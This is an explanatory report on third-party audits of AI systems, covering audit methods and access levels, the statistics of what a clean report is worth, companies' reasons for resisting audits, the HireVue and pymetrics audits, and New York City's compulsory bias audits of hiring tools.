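# Third-party audits of AI systems: why companies doubt them and what they catch

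## What an AI audit is and how to tell whether it works

An AI audit assesses an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against criteria set in advance. The criteria may come from a law, a technical standard, a contract or the company's own published promises. In a third-party audit, the examiner is independent of both the company that built the system and the people who use it. The company being examined is called the auditee. Customers, regulators and the public hope to get assurance from the audit, meaning grounds for confidence that the system meets the criteria.

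Auditors have examined software that screens job applicants, face recognition, scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and more recently frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) traces the practice to financial accounting, safety inspection and field experiments in the social sciences. In one such experiment, from 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with similar fictitious CVs under white-sounding or black-sounding names, and the white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks. A financial auditor normally works with the firm and reassures its investors, whereas Bertrand and Mullainathan tested employers for discrimination without being invited. The term "AI audit" covers both approaches.

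### Who does the examining

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (International Organization for Standardization, 2026) sorts audits by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself or has someone do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, the examiner has an interest in the organisation and is typically a customer checking a supplier. In a third-party audit, the examiner is an independent body, such as a certification firm or government regulator.

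AI researchers often use the same audit terms differently. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, defines second-party auditors as the company's contractors and third-party auditors as people with no contractual tie to the company. The ambiguity has caused disputes. Pymetrics, which screens job candidates for employers, funded an audit in which outside researchers examined its code and tested it on deliberately biased data. When the company marketed the published study as a third-party audit, many researchers objected in an open letter, citing the funding and the several Pymetrics employees among the authors. HireVue, a competitor, was audited by the consultancy ORCAA. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and of requiring people to sign a non-disclosure agreement to read the report.

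The stricter usage would exclude most certifications, since companies themselves approach the bodies that certify them. It is more practical to keep the ISO sense and record each audit's contract, along with who could hold back the findings. The Pymetrics study would have difficulty qualifying under either definition because of who wrote it. Independence can also limit an auditor's access and influence. According to *Who Audits the Auditors?*, internal auditors should in theory have the best access to a system and the best chance of getting it changed, but companies seldom publish what these auditors find. In a rare case that became public, Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

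People also use "audit" for several related activities, including evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation operating it. An audit may contain many evaluations, but it adds a standard to judge against and a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. For example, an evaluator might ask a chatbot a thousand chemistry questions, and an auditor would judge whether the answers and the developer's safeguards together satisfy the limits in the developer's safety policy.

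Certification is narrower than auditing. An independent body issues a certificate, which ISO's *Conformity assessment* describes as written assurance that a product, process or service meets specific requirements. Unlike an audit report, a certificate is issued only if the result is positive. European law requires a related check for the sale of some high-risk AI systems. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes the "notified bodies" that EU member states designate to check such systems against the AI Act.

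An impact assessment estimates a project's effects on people, for instance on equality or data protection. The organisation running the project often carries it out itself, as the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit notes in *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021). The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) places audits later, mostly after a system has gone into use, when an outsider can compare its behaviour with the developer's claims.

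### Methods and the access they need

Auditors draw on a fairly small stock of methods, and the choice among them largely settles which faults an audit could ever find.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Fault it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome statistics by group | Records of decisions, with each person's group | Unequal selection rates |
| Benchmark tests by subgroup | Test cases with known answers for every subgroup; ability to run the system | Higher error rates for some groups |
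| Paired tests that vary one attribute | Ability to submit matched inputs | Decisions that change with race, sex or another attribute alone |
| Validation on new data | Predictions and true outcomes from a place or period that played no part in development | Accuracy below the developer's claims |
| Review of documents and processes | Policies, logs, test records, staff interviews | Missing controls, poor data, rules that staff ignore |
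| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) | Ability to query the system; skill and time | Inputs that defeat safeguards or draw out harmful output |
| Inspection of model internals | Weights and activations, often permission to retrain | Dormant capabilities, rare failures, bad reasoning behind acceptable outputs |

Outcome statistics and document reviews can each miss problems that the other would catch. A commonly used outcome statistic is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. *The argument for holistic AI audits*, a guest article on the OECD's AI website, describes a hypothetical employer whose algorithm favours one group and who then adjusts the scores until the rates look balanced. US federal law forbids changing scores on the basis of protected characteristics, but the statistics would not reveal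 the change. A review of the employer's procedures might well uncover it. But such a review can also approve a safeguard that is sensible on paper and does nothing in practice, because the reviewers haven't checked the system's outputs.

The results of red-teaming depend heavily on who does it. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people attacked generative AI products with and without an AI assistant. The assistant raised the average success rate from 4.0% to 14.2%, but 35 people never succeeded. Other participants did find problems, so if one of those 35 had reported none, that would have reflected a weak search as much as a safe product.

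Benchmarks also depend on choices that a reader cannot check, though they look more objective. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own tests of whether safety benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. They identified five kinds of failure in the testing software that could produce an audit's conclusion without showing up in the reported numbers. None of their results met their own six-point standard for confirmation. The study covered two models and five benchmarks, which is enough to establish that the problem exists but not how common it is.

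Most of these methods require a certain level of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access opens up those workings in full, including the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and activations (the values it computes while handling an input). In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) also include in white-box access the freedom to fine-tune the model, which means training it further to see what emerges. They add "outside-the-box" access to cover documentation, source code, training data and the developer's own test results. An auditor who has all of a model's weights may still not know what data it was trained on or how customers use it.

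*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because its results reflect how the system behaves in practice, whatever its design. But Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can try more than a small fraction of the possible inputs. The auditor's choice of inputs therefore shapes the result, and a developer who knows the tests can fix those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. The results also apply only to the version the auditor queried. Brundage and colleagues point out that filters, hidden instructions and connected tools can change while the model stays the same, so an auditor may test a configuration that no customer ever uses.

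These positions are closer than they look. A black-box test gives strong evidence of a fault when it finds one, but only weak evidence that the fault is absent when it doesn't. Experiments with planted faults give some measure of how much the extra access helps.

Some methods produce scores rather than yes-or-no verdicts. A hospital's software may give each patient a risk score, and an auditor's test may give each system a suspicion score. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of how well such scores separate two classes. It equals the chance that a random member of the class of interest (such as a patient who falls ill or a faulty system) scores higher than a random member of the other class, with ties counting half. Suppose two faulty systems score 0.9 and 0.4, and two sound ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The faulty system scores higher in three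 of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

AUROC does not show where to set the threshold for flagging a system. At a threshold of 0.5, the test in this example catches one of the two faulty systems and wrongly flags one sound system. At 0.3, it catches both faulty systems and still wrongly flags only one sound system. The AUROC is the same in both cases, so a test with a respectable AUROC can still perform poorly in use if its threshold is badly chosen.

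### From a fault to a repair

For an audit to remove a fault, four things have to happen in order. The fault must lie within the audit's scope, the auditor must detect it, the auditor must report it, and somebody must fix it. The chance of a good outcome is the product of the chances at each step:

P(fixed) = P(in scope) × P(detected, if in scope) × P(reported, if detected) × P(fixed, if reported)

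If removing a fault takes four steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, an audit regime removes only 41% of faults (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Scope is the easiest step to overlook, because an audit can be accurate about everything it covers and still mislead. Brundage and colleagues call treating one part as if it stood for the whole an abstraction error. A developer may run dozens of versions of its models, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product, and an audit of the flagship model doesn't cover the others. A company may also protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the safeguards the auditor approved.

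Faults are hard for an outside auditor to detect because the ones that reach the auditor are those the auditee has already missed. A second reviewer with the same habits as the first will tend to miss them too. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) builds this problem into a mathematical model of audits of AI agents. In the model, an internal audit that relies on a second AI agent from the same family finds and reports at most 5.9% of the missed faults in any class.

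The model also treats reporting a fault as separate from detecting it. The assumed probability that reviewers report a fault they have caught is 0.6 at the lowest grade of independence that earns any credit, and rises through 0.9 to 1.0 at the highest. Nobody has measured these probabilities, but the separation is sound because an auditor can find a fault and then understate it, omit it or agree to keep it confidential.

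Remediation, the change that removes the fault, is usually outside the auditor's power. The ISO guidelines list follow-up as a separate stage after the audit is completed, so an audit can be properly finished while the fault remains. A fault can also be repaired before the report is published. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors of frontier models to work with developers and leave room for repairs before publication, so a favourable public report may not mention a fault that the audit helped to fix. Counting favourable reports is therefore a poor way to judge auditors, whether a high count is taken as a good sign or a bad one.

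### What a clean report is worth

An audit can provide assurance without detecting much. Mökander draws here on Michael Power's book *The Audit Society* (1997), which describes financial auditing as a "ritual of verification" whose main function is to produce comfort. Independent experts visit, follow a recognised procedure and sign a report, and people feel safer whether or not the tests could have found anything. Some of that comfort is justified, since a company that expects inspection may take more care beforehand. But where safety inspection has become box-ticking, the false sense of security can make accidents more likely.

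How much a clean report should reassure anyone depends on three numbers: the share of systems that are faulty to begin with, the share of faulty systems that the audit reports as faulty (the detection rate), and the share of sound systems that it wrongly flags. The detection rate combines the effects of scope, detection and reporting. Suppose that one system in five is faulty and that the audit flags 10% of sound ones. Among 1,000 systems, 200 are faulty and 800 are sound, and the results for a stronger and a weaker audit are as follows.

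| | Detection rate 60% | Detection rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty systems with an adverse report | 120 | 40 |
| Faulty systems with a clean report | 80 | 160 |
| Sound systems with an adverse report | 80 | 80 |
| Sound systems with a clean report | 720 | 720 |
| Chance of a fault after a clean report | 80 in 800 = 10% | 160 in 880 = about 18% |
| Chance of a fault after an adverse report | 120 in 200 = 60% | 40 in 120 = about 33% |

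Before any audit, a buyer faces a 20% chance of getting a faulty system. A clean report from the stronger audit halves that risk. A clean report from the weaker one lowers it to about 18%, which is too small a change to matter for most purposes. If p is the share of systems that are faulty, d the detection rate and f the false-flag rate, the chance of a fault after a clean report is p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]. When d equals f, this chance is still p, so an audit that flags faulty systems no more often than sound ones provides no information. This is the case for any fault outside the audit's scope.

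Weak reporting also makes a clean report less reliable. An auditor who finds 60% of faulty systems but reports only 60% of those has a detection rate of 36%, and a system that gets a clean report from that auditor still has a 15% chance of being faulty. The risk also depends on how common faults are. If half of all systems were faulty, a clean report from even the stronger audit would leave a 31% chance of a fault.

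The weaker audit also produces more clean reports, 880 against 800, and twice as many cases of false assurance, which are favourable results for systems that have the fault the audit was meant to find. A company that wants a certificate for its website, or that is audit-washing (using a narrow or weak audit to suggest a thorough check), therefore has good reason to prefer it, but one that wants to learn about its product has reason to distrust it, because two out of three of its adverse reports are false alarms.

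Readers of audit reports can rarely tell how much assurance an audit provides. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" between what the public believes an audit guarantees and the narrower job the auditor has taken on. They propose four levels of assurance to make the difference clear. In January 2026, they placed the best current practice for frontier models at the lowest level, "limited assurance", which typically involves a few weeks' work on a particular system, mostly through black-box access. They think audits at the two lowest levels may catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception.

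A label of that kind describes effort and access but does not give a detection rate. The findings of an ordinary audit don't give one either, because the auditor does not know which faults went unnoticed. To estimate the rate, someone has to either plant a fault and send auditors to look for it or wait for events to reveal what an earlier audit missed. The estimate also needs a false-flag rate beside it, as *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* recommends, because an auditor who condemned every system would have a detection rate of 100%.

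## Why companies doubt outside audits, and why some buy them

A company deciding whether to hire an AI auditor, like someone reading an audit report, can rarely tell how likely the auditor is to find a fault. It also has to think about cost, trade secrets and lawsuits. Most of the evidence on these worries comes second-hand, from people who sell audits. *Who Audits the Auditors?* surveyed 152 people in and around the field and interviewed ten. The auditors among them ranked potential clients' reluctance and the cost of the work as their two biggest barriers, but only 56 of the 152 had ever worked on an AI audit. *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), from the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, has a similar limitation, since the regulators interviewed assurance providers and not their customers.

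### No agreed standard and no easy way to judge an auditor

AI auditors have mostly had to choose their own criteria, whereas accountants check a company's books against published rules. Only 7% of practitioners in the survey for *Who Audits the Auditors?* used a standardised framework and set of tools. Two auditors could examine the same hiring software, one for legal compliance and the other for accuracy, reach different verdicts and both be right. A customer who cared about accuracy would learn little from a favourable verdict on compliance.

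Standards have improved since that survey. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. By September 2025, the UK's national accreditation service, UKAS, was piloting accreditation for bodies that certify companies against it. But a company can manage its AI in an orderly way and still sell an inaccurate product. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) acknowledges that technical standards are still developing, so it is unclear which standards AI systems and their auditors should have to meet.

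People in the field also disagree about how much to standardise, so a company that waits for an agreed standard before getting an audit could wait a long time. In the same survey, 47% wanted regulation to define an AI audit explicitly, while 53% preferred standards and guidelines without a fixed definition. Cathy O'Neil, who founded the audit consultancy ORCAA, feared that a legal definition would be too narrow.

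Buyers also have trouble telling good auditors from bad ones. The UK government counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, worth about £1 billion in 2024, but says the quality of what they sell is unclear. Some certificates of competence exist, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issues them, and plans to certify auditors are at an early stage.

The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report that found up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Governance tools are a wider category than audits, and the figure refers to possible harm, not recorded harm, so it doesn't show how many auditors give harmful advice. Still, it gives buyers a reason to ask why an auditor chose a particular measurement, even one from a published tool.

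An auditor's size is also a poor guide to its quality. Providers told the DRCF that small firms may lack the staff for tailored technical work, while large ones may lack expertise in niches such as face recognition and recruitment algorithms. Companies could judge an auditor by its earlier reports, but few are public. *Who Audits the Auditors?* reports that, of 43 auditors asked for a link to their audit process, seven supplied some documentation and four linked to results. Several said that client confidentiality prevented them from sharing more. Companies' doubts about quality are therefore well founded, though clients' own secrecy makes those doubts harder to resolve.

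### Cost, delay and results that expire

Half of the ten interviewees in *Who Audits the Auditors?* named cost as a barrier. O'Neil attributed this to the expense of putting fairness constraints on an algorithm, which suggests that the auditor's fee is only part of the cost. If an audit finds a fault, the company must either pay for a repair, which can be expensive even when the audit was cheap, or keep selling a product it knows is faulty.

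Providers told the DRCF that some companies put commercial delivery ahead of a review that might delay a launch. The UK government's evidence on delay comes from cybersecurity, where approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, takes six months to a year on average. Many firms have opted out because of the cost. An AI audit can be much quicker. ORCAA audited the hiring-software company HireVue in April and May 2020, although HireVue didn't release the report until January 2021. That audit was narrow in scope, as quick audits will often have to be.

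By the time a report appears, the company may have changed the system. A Northeastern University team audited pymetrics, another hiring-software company, and published the results in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues). The paper's conclusions cover only the company's claims and source code in the summer of 2020, not later or modified products.

A finding about one model goes out of date when the company replaces that model, but a finding about the procedure for building and checking models can last through many replacements if the company keeps following the procedure. Wilson and colleagues mainly audited the procedure, because pymetrics built a separate model for each client's job and nobody could have audited them all by hand.

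Continuous monitoring is another way to deal with audits going out of date. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* describes a service from the company Arthur that monitors algorithms in use and would alert a lender, for example, if its software began rejecting more women. But companies have to keep paying for monitoring instead of buying a single audit, and it detects only the kinds of change that someone has decided to track.

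### Trade secrets and evidence for a lawsuit

An auditor may need a company's training data, model or internal records, and the company may not want to hand them over. The UK government points out that companies may fear losing commercial secrets, giving away more than the auditor needs and putting their systems' security at risk. The worry is especially acute for frontier developers, whose model weights would be valuable to a thief. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 58% of auditors working under contract and 50% of those with no contractual tie reported lacking necessary access to data or technical parts of the system, but no internal auditor did.

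The pymetrics audit suggests that companies worried about secrecy can often negotiate terms instead of refusing an audit. The company put its code and data on a virtual machine, and the auditors agreed to do all their analysis there. Non-disclosure rules covered the source code, data and internal manuals. Wilson writes in *Algorithm Audits* that he also had to sign an agreement not to work for any competitor. In exchange, the team kept the right to publish unfavourable results. The public did lose some technical detail, because the final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, omits its section on model training at the company's request. The academic paper describes the same process in less technical terms.

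Fear of creating evidence is harder to deal with. O'Neil told The Markup that lawyers worry an audit will find a problem the company can't fix, and that the company will then lose "plausible deniability". She called this the most common reason she doesn't get a job. Three interviewees in *Who Audits the Auditors?* gave similar accounts. One, who led internal audits at a social media company, described firms that preferred not to examine their data because they expected to find a problem and then have to fix it.

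An employer could be liable for software that it had never tested. US employment law recognises "disparate impact", in which a practice that looks neutral produces substantially different outcomes for a protected group, whatever the employer intended. An audit report would, however, give a rejected applicant evidence that is otherwise hard to get, and it would make any later failure to act look worse. So it is reasonable for a company to fear an audit, particularly if it can't afford to fix the software. That fear is a poor argument that audits are useless, because it depends on audits being able to find faults.

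Contracts can reduce this risk. The pymetrics agreement gave the company 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors discussed it publicly, a practice borrowed from cybersecurity. Changes in the law may also reduce it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) points to a 2025 executive order that put disparate-impact liability under scrutiny, with unclear consequences for employment policy. If that liability weakened, a written record would be less risky for companies, but they would also have less legal reason to pay for an audit.

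### What customers want and what surveys have measured

A company might accept these drawbacks if customers rewarded it for being audited. Providers told the DRCF that clients bought assurance mainly to protect their reputation, and that regulation was becoming a more important reason. They also said that many firms were unaware of the value of external checks. That may be true, but providers have a commercial interest in saying so.

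BSI's *Trust in AI* (2025) comes closest to measuring demand. BSI, the British standards body, polled more than 850 business leaders in eight countries. Of these, 54% said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them, and 67% said they would trust them more if there were greater transparency about the data the tools use. BSI didn't report whether the leaders would pay more for a validated product or reject one without validation.

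Two American surveys from 2026 are about passing an audit. Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) covers senior leaders in ten industries, and *Schellman finds AI governance gap amid regulatory pressure* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a survey of professionals involved in AI governance.

| Survey | Respondents | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI | More than 850 leaders in eight countries, 2025 | 54% would trust AI tools more after external validation | Appeal of validation to buyers |
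| BSI | Same poll | 53% are confident that they can conduct regular audits of AI systems | Ability to run audits |
| Grant Thornton | 950 US leaders, February to March 2026 | 78% are less than strongly confident of passing an outside audit of their AI governance at 90 days' notice | Expected result |
| Schellman, in Mitchell | 525 US professionals, August 2026 report | 74% believe that they are ready for an AI audit | Readiness |

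The last two results can both be true because the surveys asked different questions of different people. Someone who is fairly confident of passing can count towards both Grant Thornton's 78% and Schellman's 74%. Grant Thornton also set a 90-day deadline and asked executives, most of them from operations, finance and IT. Schellman asked people who work on AI governance, who may know more about their company's preparations but may also want to think well of them. Only 27% of Schellman's respondents called their governance programme fully mature. The Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit* blurs the difference between lacking strong confidence and being "not confident", which is a stronger description.

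We can't tell from either result whether companies think audits are worth having. A leader who expects to fail an audit presumably thinks the auditor would find something. A leader who thinks audits are worthless might expect to pass easily and still refuse to pay for one. Leaders who expect to fail may need time to prepare, while those who see no value in audits need evidence that they catch faults or win customers.

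Few surveys directly measure whether companies doubt the value of outside audits. The published results from BSI, Grant Thornton and Schellman don't show how many companies considered an audit and turned it down because they expected little benefit. Grant Thornton reports that 58% of organisations with fully integrated AI saw revenue growth from it, against 15% of those still piloting, and credits good governance. But a company that uses AI throughout its business has more opportunity to earn money from it, with or without an auditor. In the Schellman survey, 39% said that governance had increased customer trust, but that figure covers all governance work, which may include little or no outside auditing.

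The sponsors have a commercial interest in the subject. BSI sells certification audits and AI model testing, and its report ends with several pages about its services. Schellman sells compliance audits. Grant Thornton, an accounting and advisory group, works with companies on AI. These interests may help explain why the sponsors ask whether companies are ready for an audit more often than whether companies need one, though they don't make the sponsors' numbers false.

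### What ORCAA checked at HireVue

HireVue and pymetrics bought audits in 2020, when no law required them to. HireVue, which sells video interviews and automated assessments, had faced criticism that its algorithms were biased. It hired ORCAA for the audit and published the results in January 2021.

ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of HireVue's ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, including university recruits. The software scored recorded interview answers and games for eight qualities, such as communication and adaptability. In the case ORCAA studied, the highest-ranked candidates went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected and a human reviewed the rest. ORCAA left out HireVue's custom assessments, which might predict sales or job performance for a particular employer.

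The audit was mostly discussions. ORCAA interviewed HireVue staff, a client, an AI fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, asking how the algorithm could fail and what that would mean for them. It then ranked their concerns and agreed on possible remedies with HireVue. It reviewed documents about testing but, The Markup reported, did not examine the algorithm's code or training data. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said that the company had not restricted access and that ORCAA had chosen to focus on the people affected.

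This method did find a problem. HireVue's software sent about 5% of videos to a human scorer because they contained too little for the algorithm to score. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data included enough short answers and began scoring them automatically, which closed the gap in how often videos went to a human. ORCAA does not report whether the affected candidates then received better or worse scores, so it is hard to know whether the change helped them.

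ORCAA also noted that HireVue had compared the scores of native and non-native English speakers but still had to look at regional accents. The auditors accepted the company's assurances about the status of these and other steps without checking for themselves. They found and reported a fault, but the evidence that it was fixed comes from HireVue.

HireVue's public announcement was broader than ORCAA's audit. ORCAA's report covered ready-made assessments for early-career hiring, and said that "the assessments" worked as advertised on fairness and bias. HireVue (2021) quoted that sentence but changed "the assessments" to "[HireVue] assessments". The next sentence of the press release named the early-career case but called it representative. ORCAA described the case as "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business overall, and had encouraged the company to pick a challenging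 example.

### What the auditors checked at pymetrics

The pymetrics audit was more technical. Job applicants played online games, and the company's software compared their play with that of a client's successful employees. Pymetrics promised that every model would satisfy the four-fifths rule before it was used. Under this US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection process disadvantages a group.

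Wilson and colleagues investigated five questions:

- whether the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly;
- whether models used race or gender as an input;
- whether bad training data could get a biased model past the tests;
- whether staff had safeguards against human error or misconduct;
- whether the preparation of data could distort the fairness tests.

The auditors read source code from seven completed client projects and a blank template, and studied one project in depth with its data. To test the third question, they acted as a dishonest client and supplied deliberately skewed training data. Every route through the code led to the fairness tests. Given the skewed data, the software either failed to produce an acceptable model or corrected the bias.

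The auditors did find that nothing in the software stopped a pymetrics data scientist from skipping the tests and uploading a biased model. The company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection. They also found that the method for filling in missing game results affected demographic groups differently, but this did not substantively affect the fairness tests. They concluded in their final report that pymetrics had passed, subject to stated limits.

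Before the work began, the auditors agreed not to question the company's choice of the four-fifths rule or to test combinations of race and gender. They did not examine whether the games predicted job performance. They also left out the company's yearly checks on models already in use, so the audit covered fairness tests run before launch but not results for real applicants.

Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to Northeastern, and the university received all the money before the auditors delivered their findings. Wilson and colleagues argued that unpaid audits would exclude researchers without other funding and exploit graduate students. To protect their independence, the auditors kept their tests secret from the company and published the contract and budget. They wrote the final report alone, but four pymetrics employees, including the chief executive, then co-authored the academic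 paper with them. The paper states that the company did not alter the audit's methods or results.

Later evidence shows how much the limits mattered. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics models screened between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, well above the threshold. Pymetrics researchers had earlier published a similar aggregate result.

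But an average across many jobs can hide opposite disparities. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. The model for one job recommends 40 Black and 60 white applicants, and the model for the other recommends 60 Black and 40 white applicants. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.67, but the combined ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. US guidelines apply the test to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues did the same. Among positions with enough data, 10.6% had an adverse impact on Black applicants, meaning a ratio below 0.8 that was statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions. About a quarter of all applications from Black candidates went to those positions.

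These results don't show that the Northeastern team made a mistake. It had tested whether the code enforced the rule before launch, using a reference group of past players with equal numbers from each protected group. Real applicants for a particular job may play the games differently from that group, which could explain how a model passed the test before launch but failed the later one. The later study also covers models from before and after the audit, and about 60% of applicants had not reported their race. Still, an employer who took the audit as a guarantee of fair results in its own hiring would have been falsely reassured, because the audit had excluded the check that might have revealed the problem.

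### The charge of audit-washing

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* compares audit-washing to greenwashing because in both, a company claims credit for work it hasn't done. An audit isn't audit-washing just because it is narrow, and ORCAA and the Northeastern team both clearly stated the limits of their audits. It is less clear whether HireVue and pymetrics described the audits fairly to people who were unlikely to read the reports.

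Critics said HireVue had not. In an article reposted by Low (2021), the writer objected to the partial quotation and pointed out that the audit had left out the facial analysis and performance predictions that HireVue had been criticized for. The non-disclosure terms barred the writer from quoting the passages that supported the complaint. Liz O'Sullivan, a co-founder of Arthur, told The Markup that turning ORCAA's careful analysis into marketing undermined the legitimacy of the whole field.

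HireVue replied that anyone could download the report and that its press release had specified which use was audited. Zuloaga said that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use and that the one chosen overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates took. The company had also stopped building facial analysis into new assessments in early 2020, before the audit, but was still removing it from older models. O'Neil declined to comment on the audit, but in its report ORCAA gave HireVue credit for volunteering and took the company's response to the findings as evidence that it cared about fairness.

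HireVue's reply partly answers the charge that it overstated the audit, since a careful reader of the press release could learn that the audit covered early-career hiring. But that reader would also think the case was representative, which the auditors had expressly declined to say, and could not share the report with anyone else. The charge still seems fair, even though the audit prompted at least one change to the product.

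Critics of the pymetrics audit objected mainly to the company's relationship with its auditors. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) shared the open letter's objections to the funding and authorship, and also criticised the company's role in setting the scope. They doubted that the paper would have appeared if the results had contradicted the company's claims. Pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently audited".

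The auditors had anticipated much of this. They were paid in advance, which removed the most obvious incentive to please the client, and their contract allowed them to publish bad news. Young and colleagues acknowledged that the authors had been open about the arrangement, but thought that disclosure did not settle the matter. Their concern about scope is reasonable, because upfront payment can protect an auditor's answers but doesn't help if the company has kept the most awkward questions out of the contract. Employers also couldn't tell from the words "independently audited" which questions, if any, had been left out.

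A company can also commission an audit, receive severe criticism and do little about it. Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and campaigners. The final 89-page report criticised its handling of hate speech and election misinformation, and called its approach to civil rights too reactive and piecemeal. Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, promised to adopt more of the proposals, but not all of them. The case is evidence that auditors sometimes criticise the company paying them, but the German Marshall Fund also treats it as a warning about audits that nobody can enforce.

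Auditors report that companies often fail to act on their recommendations. *Who Audits the Auditors?* found that 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the auditee did not make, and 65% said they lacked a commitment from auditees to fix problems within a set time. Some of those recommendations may have been impractical or wrong. But whether an audit improves a product depends on the company's response as well as the auditor's skill.

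HireVue kept buying audits. For one, Richard Landers, a professor who also runs a consultancy, interviewed its scientists and reviewed nearly 1,000 pages of documents. HireVue presented the result as affirming the scientific basis of its assessments. In January 2023 it hired DCI Consulting Group to check its algorithms for race, gender and intersectional bias. HireVue (2023) gave a more practical reason for this audit: its customers might need the research to support their use of its algorithms under New York City's new law on hiring tools.

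## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring tools

HireVue and pymetrics volunteered for their audits. Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, employers that use certain software to choose staff in the city have had to commission a bias audit every year since July 2023 and publish the results. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Because the results are public, researchers have been able to compare more than a hundred audits, which is seldom possible with audits that companies buy voluntarily.

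### What the law requires, and of whom

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, summarises it on its web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. An employer or employment agency may not use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. The employer hires the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the company or the result. The notice must name the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. It also tells candidates they can ask for an alternative process, though the employer need not provide one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it.

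The law covers hiring and promotion for jobs in the city, including remote jobs that report to an office there. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the law applies to software tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI and that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

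An employer's duties therefore depend on how it uses its software as well as on the software itself. Suppose two employers buy the same test. One gives the test score 60% of the weight and an interview 40%, so the law applies. The other reverses the weights and is exempt. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and applicants have no way to check.

The duties fall on employers, although most of them lease their tools from vendors. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) explain in *Null Compliance* that a city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. The vendor usually holds the training data and the details of how the system works, so the employer often can't give them to the auditor it hires.

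Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant, so an employer cannot easily work out how much it could be fined for ignoring the law.

### The figures an auditor must publish

The law requires statistics by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It does not cover age, disability or pregnancy, even though employers have long discriminated on those grounds too.

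For a tool that accepts or rejects candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selected (the selection rate), then divides it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. If a tool advances 60 of 200 men and 33 of 150 women, the selection rates are 0.30 and 0.22. The men's impact ratio is 1.0 and the women's is 0.22 / 0.30, or about 0.73.

The women's ratio is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, which comes from US federal guidelines of 1978, so it would be a reason to investigate. It would not prove illegal discrimination, because the employer might be able to show that the test measures something the job requires. A ratio above 0.8 does not protect an employer from a lawsuit either.

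Many tools give candidates a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above the median of everyone in the sample. The impact ratio then compares scoring rates between groups. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, criticise the use of the median because employers rarely use it as their cut-off.

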